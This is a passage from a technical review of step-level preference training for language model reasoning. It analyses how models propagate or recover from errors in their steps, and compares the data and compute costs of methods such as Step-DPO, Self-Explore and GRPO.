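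The researchers sorted 21,238 continuations by whether the model ignored the altered step and still answered correctly, explicitly corrected the step, or ended with a wrong answer.

| Position of the altered step | Ignored (%) | Corrected (%) | Carried into the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 37.2 | 29.3 | 33.5 |
| Middle | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| Late | 53.9 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

In the formula, $r$ was about 67% for early errors and 78% for late ones. In much of this recovery, the model repaired nothing and carried on as if the altered step were not there. The true share of repairs is probably even lower than the table suggests, because two people who checked 500 continuations judged that 86 of the 119 automatically labelled as corrected had only ignored the error. The sample was weighted towards cases that were hard to classify.

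Early errors did more harm partly because more steps followed them. The model carried the error into its answer in 19.7% of cases with one or two steps left, and in 41.0% with nine or more. Among continuations with three or four steps left, the rate no longer fell steadily from early to late errors: it was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. Hard tasks were overrepresented among the late errors in that group, so the effect of position is hard to isolate.

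Task difficulty mattered far more than position. Of the errors, 3.9% carried through to Gemma's answer on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. The last figure is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. But changing numbers in multi-step arithmetic problems, where scoring is simpler, led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A recovery rate measured on easy problems is therefore a poor guide to recovery on hard ones.

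These results seem to contradict the experiment on first steps, probably because the two studies altered different parts of the model's output. Liao and colleagues altered the first step of the thinking itself, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then answered correctly only 28.5% of the time. Jia and Mu altered the steps the model writes after it has finished thinking, and found that it carried between 2.7% and 16.8% of errors into its answer, depending on the dataset. If its earlier thinking was still in the context, the model could have copied the right result from there.

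Both studies may also overestimate how well models recover from their own mistakes. Jia and Mu used only questions the model could already answer, whereas natural errors tend to occur on questions it often gets wrong. Wu, Kapur and colleagues had found that small models corrected planted errors far more often than natural ones.

### What the snowball study assumes

A third study, *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (Gan, Liao and Liu, 2025), argues that errors accumulate like a snowball. It is often the most pessimistic of the three, but much of its pessimism comes from an assumption. Its theory supposes that the chance of getting step $l$ right, given that the previous step was right, is

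$$\min(\lambda e^{-l}, 1),$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $\lambda$ is a constant. Suppose $\lambda$ is large enough for the first five steps to be certain. The sixth then succeeds 37% of the time, the seventh 14% and the eighth 5%, so an eight-step solution succeeds about once in 400 attempts. Reasoning models often solve problems in far more steps than that. In an appendix, Gan and colleagues relax the assumption and require only that the chance falls towards zero as the solution grows, but this still builds in the decline.

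The experiments instead estimated the statistical dependence between model answers and reference solutions, divided by the length of the answers. Three models each answered every GSM8K problem ten times, and a larger model rewrote each reference solution ten times for comparison. Both this measure and the scores from a reward model fell as the answers got longer.

Dividing by length explains at least some of the fall, since even a constant total would shrink per token as answers grew. Harder problems also tend to need longer answers. Gan and colleagues partly addressed this by separating 500 MATH problems into five levels of difficulty. Accuracy generally fell with length within each level. But problems on the same level still differ in difficulty, and a model may write more because it is already struggling. Gan and colleagues didn't check individual steps, so their results don't establish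 that the error rate per step rises.

### Which step pairs can teach recovery

Step-DPO's pairs always start from correct steps, so they give the model no practice in recovering from an error. *DiffCoT* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to step preference methods in general. At test time a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which it never saw in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

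The objection is weaker for methods that use rollouts. In Self-Explore, a prefix can contain a wrong step from which the model sometimes recovers. The chosen continuation then reaches the right answer despite the error, and training on it rewards recovery. Search trees and Iterative Step-DPO can produce such pairs too, since they score a step by the outcomes it leads to. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the pairs from these methods contain a recovery.

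Formal proving is different because Lean rejects invalid tactics and the search then tries another branch. Most recovery from errors therefore comes from the search, regardless of what the model has learned.

Only a few methods deliberately teach models to recover from mistakes. Self-Fix Step-DPO uses repair pairs in its second stage. *EvoCUA* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer, using two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the right action is preferred to the wrong one. The second starts from the state after the mistake, and stopping to reflect is preferred to carrying on blindly.

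DiffCoT also lets the model revise its recent steps while it writes the next one. The model trains on pairs in which an improved version of those steps is preferred to a flawed one. On the hardest MATH problems, Qwen3-8B scored 14.9% with DiffCoT, 7.1% with Full-Step-DPO and 5.5% with Step-DPO. Some of this gain may come from revising at test time rather than from training on the pairs. The baseline is also surprisingly low, since Qwen3-8B started at 69.7% on even the easiest MATH problems but scored 72.9% on the whole test in the Step-DPO retest. Cao and colleagues also tested how well the model corrects itself when earlier steps are corrupted, which is a better test of their claim than overall accuracy.

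### What the training studies measured

In most studies of step pairs, the claim that errors spread less is inferred from a rise in correct final answers. A few studies also include a measurement closer to the steps.

| Study | Measurement | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues (Step-DPO) | Ranking of correct over wrong steps in held-out pairs | Avoidance |
| Rajaee and colleagues (Lean tactics) | Share of valid tactics | Avoidance |
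| Setlur and colleagues (per-step DPO) | Average step value at each position | Avoidance and recovery together |
| Kim, Lee and Kim (PRO-Step) | Correct answers that contain a flawed step | Avoidance and recovery together |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO | Wrong steps flagged, and success after attempted corrections | Recovery |

Rajaee and colleagues' prover wrote more valid tactics after online DPO but completed fewer proofs, which is a reason not to treat fewer errors as the goal. Step values avoid this problem because they measure the chance of eventual success. For the same reason, a higher value after training could mean either that the model makes fewer later mistakes or that it recovers from more of them.

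PRO-Step's figures imply that about 267 of the 1,500 answers were correct with no flawed steps when the training pairs were based only on whether the final answer was correct, and about 347 when the pairs also used verdicts on the steps. A solution without errors needs no recovery, so the increase suggests that the model became better at avoiding errors. Both counts depend on the judgement of QwQ-32B, which also labelled the training data.

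The evidence for recovery is weaker. Self-Fix flagged only a third of wrong steps after training, fewer than the alternatives did, and its higher accuracy could have another cause. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* also notes that the newer models it tested already corrected themselves more often before training, which it says is probably why they gained less. If so, training on repair pairs may help each new generation of models less.

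### Telling avoidance from recovery

Marking the errors in complete solutions, including those that reach the right answer, would be the simplest way to distinguish a lower error rate from better recovery. Under the formula, the share of solutions without any error is $(1-e)^n$, which does not depend on $r$. In the 20-step example, 36% of the original model's solutions have no errors. Halving the error rate raises this share to 60%, while recovering from half the errors leaves it at 36%, even though both changes bring final accuracy to 60%.

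A better test would compare the models before and after training on the same prefixes. To measure how well each model avoids errors, the test would have it write one next step after a correct prefix, and a person or a checking program would mark that step. About 1,000 independent steps per model would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 2.5%, since the difference would be about three times its standard error.

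A test of recovery would have each model continue from a prefix that ends in a known wrong step. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a similar test. It takes 131 problems that every tested model solves only some of the time, cuts off a wrong solution to each problem at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length, and samples 32 continuations from each point. But the first 10% of a wrong solution may contain no error, so a test of recovery would also need to mark where the first error occurs.

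That test also takes the wrong solutions from each model separately, which could make a model look better at recovering from errors than it is. Suppose half of a model's errors are minor and half are serious, and it recovers from 80% of the minor ones and none of the serious ones. Its average recovery rate is 40%. If training removes all the serious errors, the average rises to 80%, even though the model has become no better at repairing mistakes. Self-Explore could well have this effect, since it penalises the steps from which the model fails to recover. Giving both models the same wrong steps would make the comparison fair. Those steps should come from natural errors, and a control run should replace each one with a correct step to show how often the model would have failed anyway.

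The measured $e$ and $r$ could then be used to predict final accuracy. If a model did worse than predicted, its errors would probably be making further errors more likely. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) similarly compared the total error in a passage of general text with the error expected if each step had gone wrong independently. Step-DPO and Self-Fix Step-DPO would be good candidates for the full test, because they use the same original pairs and only the second stage of Self-Fix is meant to change $r$.

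## What step pairs cost to make

Lai and colleagues call Step-DPO data-efficient because about 10,000 pairs were enough to improve large models. That figure counts only the finished pairs. The team had already fine-tuned its models on 299,000 worked solutions, and it made the pairs from about 75,000 further examples plus part of AQuA, which is at least seven examples per pair.

Claims of data efficiency often mix four quantities: training pairs, problems with known answers, judgements by people or stronger models, and text generated by the model being trained. Reducing one can mean increasing another. For example, per-step DPO's eightfold gain is a reduction in the number of problems, achieved by generating more rollouts.

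*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* likewise claims that its method needs far less training data than earlier ones. It counts 10,000 pairs for the first stage and 8,416 for the second, compared with 88,900 examples for LEMMA and 927,000 for S³C-MATH. These counts exclude the judgements and continuations used to produce the original 10,000 pairs. Even by the paper's own count, the rival method S²R used less data, about 13,100 examples.

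### Counts from ten studies

A dash means that the study gives no clear total.

| Study | Training pairs | Problems | Judgements | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues (PRM800K) | none (reward model) | 12,000 | about 800,000 step labels by people | 75,000 labelled solutions |
| Lai and colleagues (Step-DPO) | 10,795 | – | – | 20 continuations per prefix |
| Hwang and colleagues (Self-Explore, DeepSeekMath on GSM8K) | 38,618 | 7,473 | none | 100 solutions per problem, then 4 continuations per step |
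| Setlur and colleagues (per-step DPO) | – | – | none | 100 solutions per problem, then 5 continuations per step for 8 wrong solutions |
| Zhang, Du and colleagues (Chain of Preference Optimization) | about 6,500 | 200, without answers | the model's own ratings | 10 candidate steps at each point |
| Xu, Mao and colleagues (Full-Step-DPO) | up to 16 per problem | – | none | 32 solutions per problem |
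| Kim, Lee and Kim (PRO-Step) | 15,877 | – | about 110,000 step labels by QwQ-32B | – |
| Xiong and colleagues (Iterative Step-DPO) | – | 9,800 | none | 8 rollouts per candidate step |
| *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (second stage) | 8,416 | reused | none, or one GPT-4o explanation per pair | none |
| Shi and colleagues (CuDIP) | – | 2,000 scored proof states per round | none | up to 640,000 proof attempts per round |

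The papers don't report enough to rank the methods by total cost. Lai and colleagues don't say how many solutions GPT-4 judged or what this cost. Setlur and colleagues report spending about $3,000 in OpenAI credits on synthetic data, and say that repeating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that computing would cost about $16,000, but this covers every experiment, not just the step pairs.

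Some of the generated text never produces a pair. In Hwang and colleagues' work with Mistral-7B, 27% of the MATH training problems had no correct solution among 100 samples. Without a correct solution to use as the chosen text, the roughly 200,000 samples for these problems produced no pairs.

### The search for one pit

Suppose a wrong solution has eight steps and the first pit is step five. Self-Explore samples four continuations after each of the first five steps. If every attempt takes eight steps in total, the continuations from these points are seven, six, five, four and three steps long. The 20 continuations contain 100 steps, as much text as 12.5 complete solutions, or 5,000 tokens at 50 tokens per step.

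The search would need fewer samples if it drew one continuation at a time and moved on after the first success. For a step whose continuations succeed half the time, this would take 1.9 attempts on average instead of four. At the pit, it would still need all four.

Hwang and colleagues report that whole-answer DPO on Mistral-7B took 38.5 GPU-hours, including fine-tuning and sampling, and Self-Explore took 41.2. The extra 2.7 hours, or 7%, went on finding pits in about 39,000 solutions. (They put the initial sampling at 7.4 million solutions, but 100 for each of GSM8K's 7,473 problems would be about 747,000.) The increase is small because both methods need the same initial samples, and the training itself takes 20 hours.

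The search takes more compute with more samples per step. Judging by the average pit positions on MATH, it needs about seven continuations per solution with four samples per step and about 100 with 32, but the extra samples don't improve accuracy.

Longer solutions also raise the cost, since there are more steps to test and each continuation is longer. If the pit is halfway through a solution of $n$ steps, the search generates as much text as

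$$\frac{4}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n/2}(n-k) = 1.5n - 1$$

complete solutions. That is 14 for a ten-step solution and 89 for a 60-step one. Hwang and colleagues' 7% therefore applies only to short solutions like theirs.

Step-DPO uses a judge to find the error, but it still has to sample a correction. In the eight-step example, its 20 continuations from step four contain 80 steps, nearly as many as Self-Explore's 100, and running the judge adds to that. For a 60-step solution with an error at step 30, the corrections take about as much text as ten complete solutions, compared with 89 for Self-Explore's pit search. A judge therefore saves a lot of sampling only when solutions are long.

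### A round of step pairs compared with GRPO

In each round of Iterative Step-DPO, Xiong and colleagues take about 3,000 problems, choose four steps in each and compare two candidates per step. With eight rollouts per candidate, one round needs

$$3{,}000 \times 4 \times 2 \times 8 = 192{,}000$$

rollouts. This counts only the executor, which writes the worked steps. Pairs for the planner would double the total if they need their own rollouts. The appendix also gives four candidates per step instead of two, which would double it again.

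To convert this to tokens, I assume that a complete answer averages 3,000 tokens under both methods. The four steps are chosen at random, so I also assume that a rollout starts halfway through an answer on average and adds 1,500 tokens. The GRPO baseline sampled four answers per problem in each of four passes, and I assume that every pass used all 9,800 problems. I leave out the short candidate steps and the compute used for training.

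| Sampling | Texts | Tokens per text | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step pairs, one round | 192,000 | 1,500 | 288 million |
| Step pairs, four rounds | 768,000 | 1,500 | 1.15 billion |
| GRPO, four passes | 156,800 | 3,000 | 470 million |

On these assumptions, making the step pairs took about 2.4 times as many tokens as GRPO. The ratio depends only on rollouts being half as long as complete answers, not on the 3,000-token figure. For each problem in a round, the 64 rollouts used as many tokens as 32 complete answers, while GRPO sampled four answers per problem in one pass. A larger group would have helped GRPO on hard problems, where all four answers were often wrong.

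Tokens from a small model take less compute, however. Xiong and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for rollouts on MATH and the logic puzzles, which made up 69% of the problems. If compute per token is proportional to model size, the 1.15 billion tokens took about as much compute as 500 million from Llama-3.1-8B. That total is close to GRPO's 470 million, though the planner's rollouts could still double it. Correcting for the different rollout model also adds some compute, because the larger model has to process the small model's text to calculate its probability.

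Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO takes a lot of compute because it has to finish every answer before it gets a reward. Their own rollouts also have to reach a final answer, so step pairs have no advantage here. Memory is a better argument for step pairs, because it limited the length of GRPO's answers. Their Step-DPO runs used four A100 GPUs, while GRPO used eight for the two larger models. They don't report total running times, so we can't compare the methods in GPU-hours.

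### What different labels cost

The eight-step solution with an error at step five allows a rough price comparison. A person who earns $30 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each of the first five steps costs $1.25. A judge model that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 400 costs about $0.008, assuming prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At $2 per GPU-hour, Hwang and colleagues' pit search cost about $0.00014 per solution, and finding a pit as late as step five might cost twice that. The wages and prices are illustrative, but the gaps are large enough that moderate changes wouldn't alter the order.

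| Source of labels | Price per solution | Reliability | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about $1.25 | Good at finding errors, but annotators often disagree | Annotators who understand the mathematics |
| Stronger model | about $0.008 | Depends on the judge and its instructions | A capable judge, preferably with a worked solution |
| Rollouts | under $0.001 | Measure the chance of success, so can penalise correct steps | A final answer and a model that sometimes reaches it |
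| Trained scorer | very low after training | Inherits errors from its training labels | A large set of labelled steps |
| Proof checker | computing time only | Reliable on validity, but does not measure usefulness | A formal statement of the problem |

A trained scorer, such as the one in CuDIP, makes sense when there are many steps to score, because the work of building it is spread over all of them.

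The prices for people and judges cover only finding the error. If the model has to write the correction itself, it must be able to solve the problem at least occasionally. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is an 82% chance that 20 continuations all fail. Step-DPO would then discard the problem after money had already been spent on finding the error. A stronger model could write the correction instead, but in Lai and colleagues' ablation such corrections helped slightly less than the model's own.

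### When old pairs can be reused

Reusing existing pairs costs almost nothing. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* trained seven models on Lai and colleagues' pairs and rearranged the same data to teach error correction. In 2025, the Qwen team used PRM800K, which dates from 2023, to train a reward model.

How long a label stays valid depends on what it measures. In the congruence problem, $-2505 + 12 \cdot 210$ equals 15 whichever model is being trained, so a judge's verdict that 30 is wrong stays correct. A rollout label describes what one model could do at one point in training. Self-Explore will probably label a correct step a pit if the model succeeds from it only 10% of the time. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the same search would label the step a pit less than 3% of the time, but the old pair would still teach the model to avoid it.

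A correct label can also become less useful once the model has stopped making the mistake, because lowering the mistake's probability further achieves little. The DPO loss partly adjusts for this if the reference model stays fixed. With $\beta = 0.4$, the factor that scales the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.018 as the gap between the log-ratios grows from 0 to 10. But if the latest model becomes the new reference, the gap returns to zero and the old pair regains its original weight.

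Iterative methods avoid this problem by making new pairs. In Pang and colleagues' whole-answer experiments, making fresh pairs for a second round helped more than using twice as many pairs in the first. Xiong and colleagues also sample new pairs in every round, but may keep old ones in a store that holds 50,000. With four steps per problem and pairs for both planner and executor, a round produces at most 24,000 pairs, so the store would not fill up before the third round.

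The Step-DPO retest offers only weak evidence that the 2024 pairs are outdated. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, both newer than the pairs, gained less on MATH than the two Qwen2-7B models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained just as much. Stronger models also have fewer errors to remove. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained only one point, but this removed 6% of its errors, the largest share of any of the seven models. A direct test would be to train one model on the old pairs and a copy of it on an equal number of new pairs from the same problems.

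Developers could also refresh only part of a dataset. They could keep the judge's verdicts and use the current model to calculate the probability of each rejected step, which takes one pass over the text. They could then drop the mistakes the model has become very unlikely to make and sample new corrections for the rest. This would still require up to 20 continuations per prefix, but no new judgements.
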